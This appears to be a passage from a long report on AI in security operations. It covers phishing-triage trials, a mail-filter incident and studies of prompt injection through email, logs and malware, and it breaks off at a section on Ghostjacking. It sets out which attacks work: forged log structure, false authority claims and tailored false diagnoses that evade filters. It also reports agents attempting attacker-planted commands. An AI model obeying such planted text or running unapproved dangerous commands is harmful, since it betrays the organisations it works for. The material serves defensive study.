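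The best evidence on this task comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

The trial used 93 messages that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found that 11 were malicious and 82 were not. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so analysts had no errors to catch. To create some, Bono changed the agent's verdict on 15 messages, from malicious to harmless on ten and from harmless to malicious on five, and attached plausible explanations.

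Each of 167 outside security analysts judged 25 messages. Five of these were malicious, and the agent's verdict was wrong on two of the 25. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the messages in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the messages that the agent called malicious first, with its verdict and reasons for every message. Bono also told them how often its verdicts were right.
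- The "blind" group (59) saw the messages in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and a malicious message was worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious messages per minute as the control group. Bono attributes 83% of this gain to a shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. In Microsoft's product, the agent closes reports it considers harmless, so analysts see only the rest. With 11 malicious messages in 93, an unaided analyst reads eight or nine reports to reach one attack, while an analyst whose agent never made a mistake would read only attacks.

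No analyst in the trial worked this way. The aware group judged all 25 messages, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the ones the agent flagged.

The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no errors. Its perfect score on 11 malicious messages is weak evidence of that, since an agent that misses up to 24% of attacks could plausibly score the same. Bono writes that in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, the agent catches close to 80% of attacks, and close to 80% of its malicious verdicts are right. With both at 80%, the gain falls to 5.0. It falls to 3.1 if one in five reports is also malicious, instead of about one in eight.

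The reported 77% improvement in verdict accuracy is a rise in F1 score, and it depends on the same assumption. F1 was 0.53 in the control group and 0.93 with a flawless agent. The unaided analysts caught 79% of attacks, but only 42% of the messages they flagged were malicious. Analysts with a flawless agent could not raise a false alarm, because every message left in their queue was malicious. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, F1 rises by 48%, to 0.77.

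That more realistic agent improved precision but not detection. Analysts working with it would have caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference could be due to chance. Bono concludes that the agent's speed does not reduce protection, but the trial is too small to rule out a real drop in detection.

### Malicious verdicts and benign verdicts

Analysts treated the agent's two kinds of verdict very differently. The table compares how often the aware group agreed with a verdict with how often the control group, which never saw the verdict, gave the same answer.

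| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% |

A malicious verdict made little difference to the analysts' answers. Both gaps are six percentage points, which is small enough to be chance, and the aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious message than the control group. Bono takes these results as evidence that analysts investigated the messages for themselves. The evidence about false alarms is fairly weak, because each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict. About half of them agreed with it, but about half of the people who hadn't seen the verdict also called the message malicious.

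When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, 46% of the aware group missed it too, compared with 17% of the control group. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts messages the agent marks as harmless, because they will tend to accept its verdict.

However, the same figures suggest that letting the agent close reports without review would miss attacks that analysts could catch. Analysts who had seen the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had cleared. If an agent is right 80% of the time, it flags 80 of every 100 attacks, and analysts confirm about 70 of those. Analysts would catch about 11 more by reading the reports that the agent would have closed, but at the trial's share of malicious mail, that would mean reading roughly 750 reports. Some teams could reasonably decide not to read them, but they would lose attacks as a result, and the number lost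 depends mainly on how many the agent misses.

### The week Exchange Online quarantined legitimate mail

A false positive does more damage in a mail filter than in a triage queue, because the recipient may never learn that the message exists. From 5 to 12 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that the fault affected incoming and outgoing mail, including messages with links to services such as Dropbox.

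Press accounts disagree about the cause. Rankiteo's *Microsoft Exchange Online Erroneously Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing*, which draws on the news site Cyber Press, attributes the errors to an overly aggressive machine-learning model. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives "an updated URL rule" as the preliminary cause. *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a news account of the company's preliminary post-incident report, also attributes the errors to rules. It describes a logic error in heuristic rules for detecting new attempts to steal passwords, which wrongly flagged thousands of legitimate web addresses.

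So the fault lay in a written rule, not a learned model. Microsoft's early updates probably added to the confusion by blaming "ever-evolving criteria", which could describe either. Learned models have also caused similar trouble. IBTimes UK reports that in May 2025 a machine-learning model in Exchange Online marked mail from Gmail as spam.

One mistake reached many organisations because Microsoft runs the filter for all of them. Customers don't install or test a new rule before it takes effect, and they had little power to overrule this one. The filter labelled the messages "high confidence phishing", and IBTimes UK reports that this label overrides most of the exceptions administrators can set. Administrators found that listing a sender as trusted made no difference. They could release messages from quarantine by hand, but this was slow.

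Microsoft chose this design deliberately. In a 2024 notice, the company retired four alerts about overrides as mostly redundant because the service now blocked high-confidence phishing by default. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes malicious messages that imitated familiar business services and exposed the risks of such overrides. The default block protects customers from their own bad overrides, but it also stops them from correcting Microsoft's mistakes.

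The repair took a week because stopping the error and undoing it were separate tasks. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates:

- On 5 February, Microsoft put the affected web addresses on an allow list. It expected this to protect new messages and began releasing the old ones.
- On 7 February, some customers reported newly quarantined mail, so the first fix was incomplete.
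- On 9 February, Microsoft found a fault in the process of unblocking addresses. It had to repair this before it could release the remaining messages.
- On 12 February, it confirmed that the incident was no longer affecting new mail, and then released the last messages.

The order mattered, presumably because a message released too early would have arrived with a dead link or gone back into quarantine. Faults in the systems that manage Microsoft's detection signatures also delayed the withdrawal of the bad rule.

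The error also stopped users from opening the affected links in Teams. The filter's false positives created false alerts for the SOC, warning administrators that someone had clicked a malicious link. Microsoft has not said how many users the incident affected.

### Mail written for the AI that reads it

Criminals have long hidden text in mail to dilute suspicious words and confuse filters. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), based on a collection of 3.8 million reported messages, describes invisible text as a routine way to evade detection. When a language model checks the mail, hidden text can also carry an indirect prompt injection.

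Attackers can put an instruction in a phishing email telling the model to classify it as safe, and models differ in how often this works. In a test reported in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), the attack succeeded 12.3% of the time against Grok-3, 4.2% against GPT-4o and 1.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. All three models are now old, and the instruction was a fixed template. An attacker who can test messages against the filter and revise them would probably succeed more often.

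The same weakness affects systems that follow links and inspect the pages. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tests hidden instructions on phishing websites and finds that even leading models are vulnerable to them, including on real phishing sites. Opening a link gives the detector more evidence but also exposes it to more of the attacker's text.

In July 2026, Microsoft began treating such mail as phishing. According to its notice to customers, the filter looks for text meant to manipulate an AI assistant, labels the message "High Confidence Phish" and quarantines it. The feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5.

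The label makes sense even though some of these messages would not deceive a person. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that the intended victim may be an assistant that reads the mailbox and could, for example, send confidential files to the attacker. Quarantine keeps the message from both the recipient and the assistant, and lets security teams use their existing investigation and release procedures.

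It also puts these messages in the same category as the legitimate mail that Exchange Online wrongly held in February. A security researcher who emails a colleague an example of prompt injection could plausibly trigger the feature. Microsoft tells customers to report false positives and, if necessary, add exceptions to their allow list. In its notice, Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks the feature catches or how much legitimate mail it stops.

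According to Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them*, the feature checks only incoming mail and does not make files, Teams messages or web pages safe for an assistant to read. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection will sometimes succeed and to design systems that limit the damage when it does.

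## Can an AI case summary be trusted when attackers wrote part of the evidence?

An AI summary can help an analyst find the important records in a case, but it is not a safe basis for closing the case. Language models omit facts and invent details even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In a security case, an intruder also chose some of the text in the evidence, and in tests such text has led models to leave the attack out of the summary.

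### From log records to a paragraph

One incident can produce millions of log entries, far more than a model can read at once. A typical system therefore works in four steps:

1. It retrieves records that seem to belong to the case, usually by searching the SIEM for an account, a machine or a period of time.
2. It selects the records that look important.
3. The model compresses them into a few sentences.
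4. The model states a conclusion, often with a suggested next step.

Each step can introduce an error. For the clerk whose account showed two sign-ins 2,000 km apart, the summary will omit the new phone number that someone registered for sign-in codes if the system retrieves only sign-in records. When the model compresses the records, it might add that the clerk was travelling, because that would explain them. It might also state as fact that the second sign-in came from the distant country, although the location is only a guess based on the network address. This loss of uncertainty is hard to spot because the record does name the country.

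A short summary has little room to explain what is uncertain. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good analysis report. The practitioners' criteria include a clear conclusion that readers can grasp quickly, as well as explicit assumptions and constraints. A model told to be brief can easily keep the conclusion but leave out the assumptions.

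### Errors without an attacker

For *DeepFaith* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert staged intrusions on a test network and compared several ways of writing the incident report. When a language model wrote it without special safeguards, the evidence did not support 32% of its claims. In an analysis of 200 reports, this method invented events at a rate of 21.4%. Fixed templates, which copy values into prepared sentences, invented events at a rate of 5.2% but missed key evidence at a rate of 22.5%.

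The DeepFaith system turns the evidence into a list of facts and instructs the model to use only those facts. It then splits the model's draft report into separate claims, compares each with the list, and has the model rewrite the report if the list supports fewer than 80% of them. This reduced unsupported claims to 8% and invented events to 6.1%.

These figures are only a rough guide to current products. The model was Llama 2 13B, from 2023, and newer models probably produce fewer unsupported claims. The measure is also imprecise, since even the templates scored 28% for unsupported claims. It counts a claim as supported if it agrees with the output of the researchers' own detection system, so a report can score perfectly and still repeat that system's mistakes.

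DeepFaith also checks only what the report contains, so a report that never mentions data theft loses no points for the omission. Omission may well be more common than invention. In software maintenance, *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) examined 80 AI summaries and found missing information in about 48% and invented content in about 12%.

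A second AI model may not catch the omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that models checking AI-written clinical notes are better at detecting false additions than missing facts. A checker can compare an added statement with the record, but to find an omission it has to work out what the note should have contained.

Automatic scores can also hide the problem. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests models on reports of cloud outages. In one outage, file uploads failed because of a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. One model attributed the failure to a generic fault in a server, an interface or a database. Its answer still scored well because it shared words such as "file upload" and "users" with the correct answer.

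### Text that outsiders put in the logs

A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives for itself. A login page typically records the username someone tried, even if no such user exists. Defenders need these records because odd addresses and usernames are often the first sign of an attack. But anyone who can reach the server can choose the text that goes into these fields, without a password or breaking in.

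Other parts of the same record are harder to fake because the defender's own system logs them, such as the time of a request and the network address it came from. But in the clerk's case, the browser name that the analyst compares across the two sign-ins came from the intruder's machine.

A language model receives the evidence and its instructions together as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An intruder can therefore use a log field for indirect prompt injection. A single web request can carry both the attack and text meant to make it look harmless.

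Real systems may shorten or alter a field before it reaches a model. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive in a working SIEM and tests which can steer the agents that read it.

### Plain orders failed, but forged records worked

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how much attacker-written text can change a model's output. For each test condition, they generated 200 logs, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of every malicious log. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response. They tested 48 conditions, combining four types of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence.

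The basic level had no defence. The next marked each field and told the model that its contents were untrusted. The other two kept this marking, but one also filtered out suspicious phrases and the other also limited the model to a fixed set of answers. Attacks had the lowest average success rate when the model was limited to fixed answers.

The table shows how often the planted text succeeded. For labels, success means the model marked a malicious log as benign. For summaries, it means the model accepted the planted text, left out the attack, or described the activity as harmless when the log showed otherwise.

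| Planted text | Labels, no defence | Labels, fixed answers | Summaries, no defence | Summaries, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order to override instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Forged structure is planted text that imitates the markers or notes a logging system might produce. It had little effect on labels but distorted 96% of undefended summaries. A label requires one decision, but a summary also requires the model to choose which facts to include and how strongly to state them, so there are more ways to mislead it. Ordinary omissions are unlikely to explain the distortion, because the model summarised the same kinds of attack without a single failure when the planted text only looked encoded.

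Across all 48 conditions, fixed answers cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. This average understates the remaining risk because it includes two types of text that almost never worked. An attacker would choose the most effective type, which still distorted 38% of summaries.

False claims of authority changed 15% of labels when the fields were only marked as untrusted, but 33% when the model also had to choose its answer from a fixed set. Fixed answers limit what the model can write, but by then it has already read the false claim. Pandey and Bhujang did not test fixed answers together with the phrase filter.

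### Why checking for a false "benign" label is not enough

A SOC that searched for known attacks the model had called benign would have missed most of the manipulated summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test. Without a defence, forged structure distorted about 115 of 120 summaries, and by the researchers' count none of these carried an explicit benign label. The summaries left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that no action was necessary. False claims of authority distorted 49% of summaries but produced an explicit benign label in only 7%.

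The count of zero may be too low. The one distorted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print says the traffic was classified as benign, so their test for a label was presumably narrower than a search for the word "benign". But even a word search would miss a summary that simply omits the attack.

Comparing the summary with the alert that opened the case would probably work better. If a rule flagged an attempt to break into a database and the summary doesn't mention it, an analyst should read the log. A simple program can make this comparison without reading the attacker's text if it uses only the rule's name.

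The exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current product would perform. GPT-4o-mini was nearly two years old when the paper appeared in May 2026, and the researchers generated their logs from templates. The attacks that deceive models also change. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, built from earlier research, predicted that plain orders would make the model suppress 92% of malicious logs, but the real model suppressed none.

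### Results from other log tests

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Their July 2026 test evaluated three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average.

Pandey and Bhujang's planted text tried not only to hide an attack but also to create false alarms, extract information and take over the model's output. Two types of text almost never worked, which lowered the average. Their models were therefore not necessarily three times as easy to deceive as GPT-4o-mini.

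The two studies' results differ less once defences are in place. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stricter instructions and output checks, and 8.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 11.8% in Pandey and Bhujang's study. An intruder who can keep sending requests could still expect some to work.

Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, and this attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. A filter that examines one entry at a time checks only fragments, while the model processes the entries together. Pandey and Bhujang could not have found this weakness because they gave their model one log at a time, whereas a real case summary has to combine many entries.

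*The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports a third test, in which planted text succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs with five open models. Results across these studies range from 16% to 83%, so a buyer can't rely on any one study's rate and would have to test the actual product.

How the analyst writes the request also makes a large difference. Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, reports a test in which AI agents examined a hacked Windows machine containing text planted to hide the evidence. The agents ran on four models, with 50 trials for each model and type of request. When the request set out the steps and required a structured answer with reasons and specific indicators, the planted text never worked against three of the models and worked in 12% of trials against gpt-oss-120B. With looser requests, it worked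 in up to 100% of trials against Qwen3-235B.

A strict answer format therefore helped much more here than in Pandey and Bhujang's test, possibly because Nakajima's format made the model report the evidence, while Pandey and Bhujang's only limited the choice of answers. The strict request also differed from the others in its detailed instructions, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. Either way, an analyst who asks for a quick impression may get a much less reliable answer than one who asks for the findings and the reasons.

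### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

This weakness has also appeared in a commercial product. The security company Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, concerns Google's AI assistant for its cloud customers, which could read and explain a customer's logs. Tenable's researchers sent a web request with planted text in the browser name field, and the cloud service logged it.

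When a user asked the assistant about the logs, the model followed the planted text. The user saw an ordinary-looking explanation with a link, which in Tenable's demonstration led to a fake Google page. To see the planted text in the log entry, the user had to click "Additional prompt details". Someone who relied on the summary to avoid reading the log would have had little reason to do that.

Any question that made the assistant search the logs could trigger the attack, even if the user never opened a suspicious entry. The attacker did not need an account. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* lists seven Google Cloud services through which an outsider could have placed malicious text in the logs, so an attacker could have sent it to many organisations at once. The researchers also thought an attacker could make the assistant collect information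 about a customer's systems and put it in a link.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had been fixed. To fix it, Google stopped displaying working links in log summaries. A link now appears as plain text with its full address, so the user can see where it leads.

This change removes the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but it affects only the model's answer, not how the model reads the log. It would not stop a summary from playing down an attack, because that requires no link. Tenable describes no other change and rated the flaw as medium risk.

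### Malware written for AI analysts

Criminals and state-backed groups already put text in malware for AI models to read. SOCs use language models to examine suspicious files as well as logs, and a malware author controls much of the text in a file. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes 84 malware samples from four families, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, that contain text meant to influence an AI analyser.

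The earliest example was a short script in which the attacker used a comment to tell AI tools that the script was harmless. The comment did not change what the script did. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Copying it takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works. In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

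More capable groups have also tried prompt injection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* that SentinelLabs researchers found injected prompts in a North Korea-linked backdoor for Apple computers.

Some attackers try to stop the model from analyzing a file instead of tricking it into a false verdict. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. Near the malicious code, the group placed the kind of request that AI models are trained to refuse, apparently hoping that the model would reject the whole file. ESET does not report that this worked. Even so, a SOC would be wise to have an analyst review any file that its model refuses to process.

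When attackers plant text in the evidence, newer models resist direct orders better than they resist false explanations. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text on 35 malicious programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. Direct orders changed none of the verdicts, but a false, coherent account of the program as a legitimate product changed 30 of them to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were much harder to deceive, but they often rated the programs as less severe and expressed less confidence. That can still help an intruder, because analysts commonly work through the most severe cases first.

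Fetterman argues that defenders should keep using AI but build their systems to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. That would stop planted instructions, but the false accounts in *ALIBI* contain no instructions, and the model treated them as accurate evidence. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to verify such claims, it still classified 15 of the 35 programs as benign.

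So it also matters who supplied each piece of evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an alert is benign, which would let an analyst see whether an outsider wrote them. In the clerk's case, a familiar browser name is a poor reason to close the alert because an intruder can copy it. An EDR record showing that the clerk's own laptop switched on the company VPN just before the second sign-in would be a much better reason.

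## What happens when an AI that reads attackers' text can also run commands?

An AI that only summarises a case can mislead the analyst, but one that can also run commands may carry out the attacker's suggestion itself. In tests, text planted in logs led some models to attempt the attacker's command in most trials, and commercial filters caught almost none of that text. Most of this evidence comes from agents that repair servers and cloud services. These agents read many of the same logs as a SOC agent.

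### From a false diagnosis to a harmful repair

A repair agent typically starts with an alert, such as a report that a website is returning many errors. It searches the logs for a cause, chooses a repair, and either recommends it to a person or carries it out.

Software commonly logs the input that caused an error, so an attacker can send input that puts a false diagnosis and a matching repair in the log. For instance, the attacker might blame the errors on a program's current version and suggest installing an older one with a known security hole. A model that accepts the diagnosis has little reason to refuse the repair, because going back to an older version is an ordinary fix.

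The server and the machine's security software then work as designed. The server accepts the agent's command because the agent has permission to change software, and the security software registers an approved tool making a permitted change. No step checks who proposed the repair. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), says that once an agent can both read a security log and change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

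The attacker only needs to mislead the agent about the cause of the fault it is trying to fix, and doesn't need to make it abandon that task.

### LogJack: eight models and 32 planted texts

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often this happens. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them among realistic entries in cloud records such as application logs and software build output. The planted commands would have widened an account's permissions, copied out data, changed settings, created new resources or run the attacker's code. Eight models, each acting as a debugging assistant with permission to investigate and fix problems, read every text in five separate trials, for a total of 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

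The table shows how often each model attempted the planted command word for word and how often it attempted any dangerous command. Shah also gave the models ten harmless logs, five times each, and repeated the attack trials with an instruction to report findings without fixing anything.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command, report only |
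|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never attempted the planted command, but it attempted a different dangerous command in 31 of its 160 trials. It attempted no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it, though the faults described in the attack logs may also have led it to try riskier repairs. Shah identified dangerous commands by simple pattern matching, which may have misclassified some of them.

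Detecting an attack did not reliably stop a model from acting. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 80% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, yet both still attempted dangerous commands in some trials. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker, but attempted the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

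Planted commands were much more effective when disguised. GPT-4o resisted one openly worded order in all five trials, but it obeyed a text that cited a made-up company procedure all five times. Devstral 2 justified one planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, zero successes in 160 trials, is less certain than the number of trials suggests. Shah calculates that the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, but this treats every trial as independent, and a model often reacts the same way each time it reads the same text, as GPT-4o did. If we count the five trials of each text as one, the result is zero successes in 32, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Even that limit applies only to texts like the ones Shah wrote.

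### Report-only instructions and harmless logs

The one-line instruction to report without fixing anything worked well for most models. Seven of the eight attempted the planted command in less than 2% of trials, and four of those never attempted it, but Llama 3.3 70B still did so in 30%. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas an agent with no tools for making changes could not have run the command at all.

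The instruction also eliminated dangerous commands on harmless logs. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B attempted one in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in nine. Some of the harmless logs described incidents that staff had already resolved and listed the repairs. Shah included these to test whether a model would repeat those repairs, which could damage a working system even without an attacker.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on attack logs. However, 14 of the 25 dangerous commands it chose on the attack logs were the attacker's own. The planted text seems to have affected which dangerous command the model chose more than how often it chose one.

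A report-only agent can still pass on a false diagnosis, and a person may then make the harmful change. Shah counted only attempted commands, so the low rates in the last column don't measure the quality of the reports.

### AIOpsDoom: tailored diagnoses in 180 trials

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested IT operations agents, which diagnose and repair faults in running software (*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, USENIX Security 2026). They counted harmful recommendations as well as harmful actions. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, worked without an account on the target system or information about its internal design. Using only what any visitor could reach, it caused errors that left a false diagnosis in the logs. The same errors could raise the alert that started the agent's investigation.

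The researchers attacked a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, all built for testing. They tested each with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The repairs were installing software from a source the attacker controlled, going back to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

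On average, the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes. The 90% is the rate of wrong diagnoses, not completed break-ins, since in practice a person might have to approve the repair.

The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. Of the three applications, the hotel service had the lowest attack success rate, 82%, largely because outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its records, and the encoding of those addresses garbled much of the planted text.

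Generic prompt injections never succeeded when Pasquini and colleagues tested them. They tried ten well-known forms, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, three times each on the combination that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored the text. A company that tested its agent only with well-known injections could therefore see no failures, even if tailored text would deceive that agent nine times in ten.

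Human approval may offer less protection than it appears to, because the agents sometimes made the attacker's false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis, so an engineer reading the report would have found an accurate detail that the attacker had not supplied.

An attacker does not always need to trigger an alert, because some agents inspect a system on a schedule. In trials with scheduled inspections, the attack succeeded 11 times out of 15 against the combination of agent and model that had been hardest to deceive.

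### Why input filters missed the planted text

Several companies offer filters that check text for prompt injection before a model acts on it. Shah ran the 32 attack texts through four of them. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results that an agent's tools return, so it could not check the logs.

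The filters detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. Shah attributes the difference to developers training such filters mostly on direct orders. Times, service names and error codes make a planted command look like routine technical writing, which is full of commands.

Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with their false diagnoses. Filters from Microsoft and Meta detected none of them, and an academic system called DataSentinel detected 15%. None of the three flagged any clean text, so someone could easily mistake the lack of an alert for a sign that the logs were safe.

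Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. They used a language model as the filter and told it to distinguish logs that describe an attack from logs that contain instructions. It caught 189 of 200 planted texts (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the planted texts came from published collections of jailbreak prompts, which look little like repair advice. The result shows that a filter can find conspicuous text in a log, but it is weak evidence that a filter would catch a plausible false diagnosis, which need not contain any order or forbidden request.

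The filter also raised the median time per log line from 0.3 to 14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. Koutidis and colleagues tried putting a smaller, faster model in front of the filter, but detection fell to 58%.

Checking the model's commands can work better than checking the text that led to them, because a command to widen an account's permissions looks much the same whatever text prompted it. Shah found that filters on commands caught some of the dangerous ones. Koutidis and colleagues let the model choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and had an ordinary program write the command.

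That prevents arbitrary commands, but the model can still choose the wrong action. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, and none ran because each needed human approval. When the staged attack involved a stolen account, the model proposed four times to block the network address but never to disable the account.

### AIOpsShield: replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues designed a defence, AIOpsShield, that does not try to recognise malicious text. It removes everything an outsider could have written before the agent reads the log. It works in three stages:

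1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a harmless marker through the application's public entry points and looks for it in the logs. This identifies the fields that outsiders can write to.
2. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of record that contained the marker. The researchers advise checking these patterns by hand.
3. When the agent requests a log, a program uses the patterns to replace each outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label.

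The original logs remain unchanged, so a human investigator can still read them.

None of the earlier attacks succeeded against agents with this defence. The attackers in the test did not adapt to it, but rewording the planted text would probably not have helped them, because the program replaces the text whatever it contains. An attacker would need a field that the defender had missed, a record that fits no pattern, or some other route to the agent, such as a tampered tool.

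The labels hardly affected the agent's normal work. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without them and 17 with them. However, the 12 tasks involved only two underlying faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose both without reading anything an outsider typed. Pasquini and colleagues say the defence is possible partly because text from users is of little help in repairing faults.

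### Where labels would hide the evidence

In security work, an outsider's text is often the main evidence. An attempt to break into a database through a website may be visible only in the text of the request. If the agent receives a placeholder such as "URL#7" instead, it cannot tell the attempt from a mistyped link.

Labels would do much less harm in the clerk's case, because two different labels would still show that the browser had changed between the sign-ins. The agent also needs the times and network addresses, which AIOpsShield would normally leave in place because an outsider cannot put arbitrary text in those fields. The defence therefore carries over better when the agent needs to compare and count pieces of text than when it needs to understand them.

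| Security task | Evidence the agent needs | Likely effect of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel | Times, network addresses, whether the browser changed | Small |
| Password guessing | Number of failed sign-ins, accounts tried, source addresses | Small |
| Break-in attempt through a website | The text of the request | Severe |
| Phishing | The wording of the message and its links | Severe |
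| Malicious script | The script itself | Severe |

A SOC could recover some of the information the labels remove by first running its detection rules on the original text, since a rule can match text without following instructions in it. The agent would then receive the label together with the name of any rule that matched, for example "URL#7, possible database attack". But this helps only with attacks that someone has already written a rule for, and a SOC would want a language model largely because it can interpret unfamiliar text.

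In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) propose removing less. Their system moves suspected planted text into a separate field, strips out the instructions, and keeps the other details of the attack for investigators. It also reports the attempt on the analysts' dashboard so that the defence doesn't hide the attack from them. The first stage relies on known signs of prompt injection, which a planted false diagnosis may not show. In the second stage, a language model checks the alert, much like the filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested.

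In the nearest test on security data, by Pandey and Bhujang, GPT-4o-mini also recommended responses to attacks. Without a defence, it advised against any action on 39% of real attacks when the text contained forged structure, and on 34% when it contained false claims of authority. A filter that removed suspicious phrases from specially marked fields reduced these figures to 8% and 21%. Removing text from security logs can therefore help, but this filter left most of the outsider's text in place, and the model had no tools. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on SOC agents but leave testing this to future research. Nobody appears to have published a test of neutral labels on security cases, so the protection they offer and the evidence lost by using them remain unmeasured there.

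### The Ghostjacking demonstrations

In August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated attacks on agents connected to three widely used services. It called the technique Ghostjacking and presented it at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. Tenet sells protection against agents that misbehave, so it has an interest in the result. The demonstrations differed in how the planted text reached the agent:

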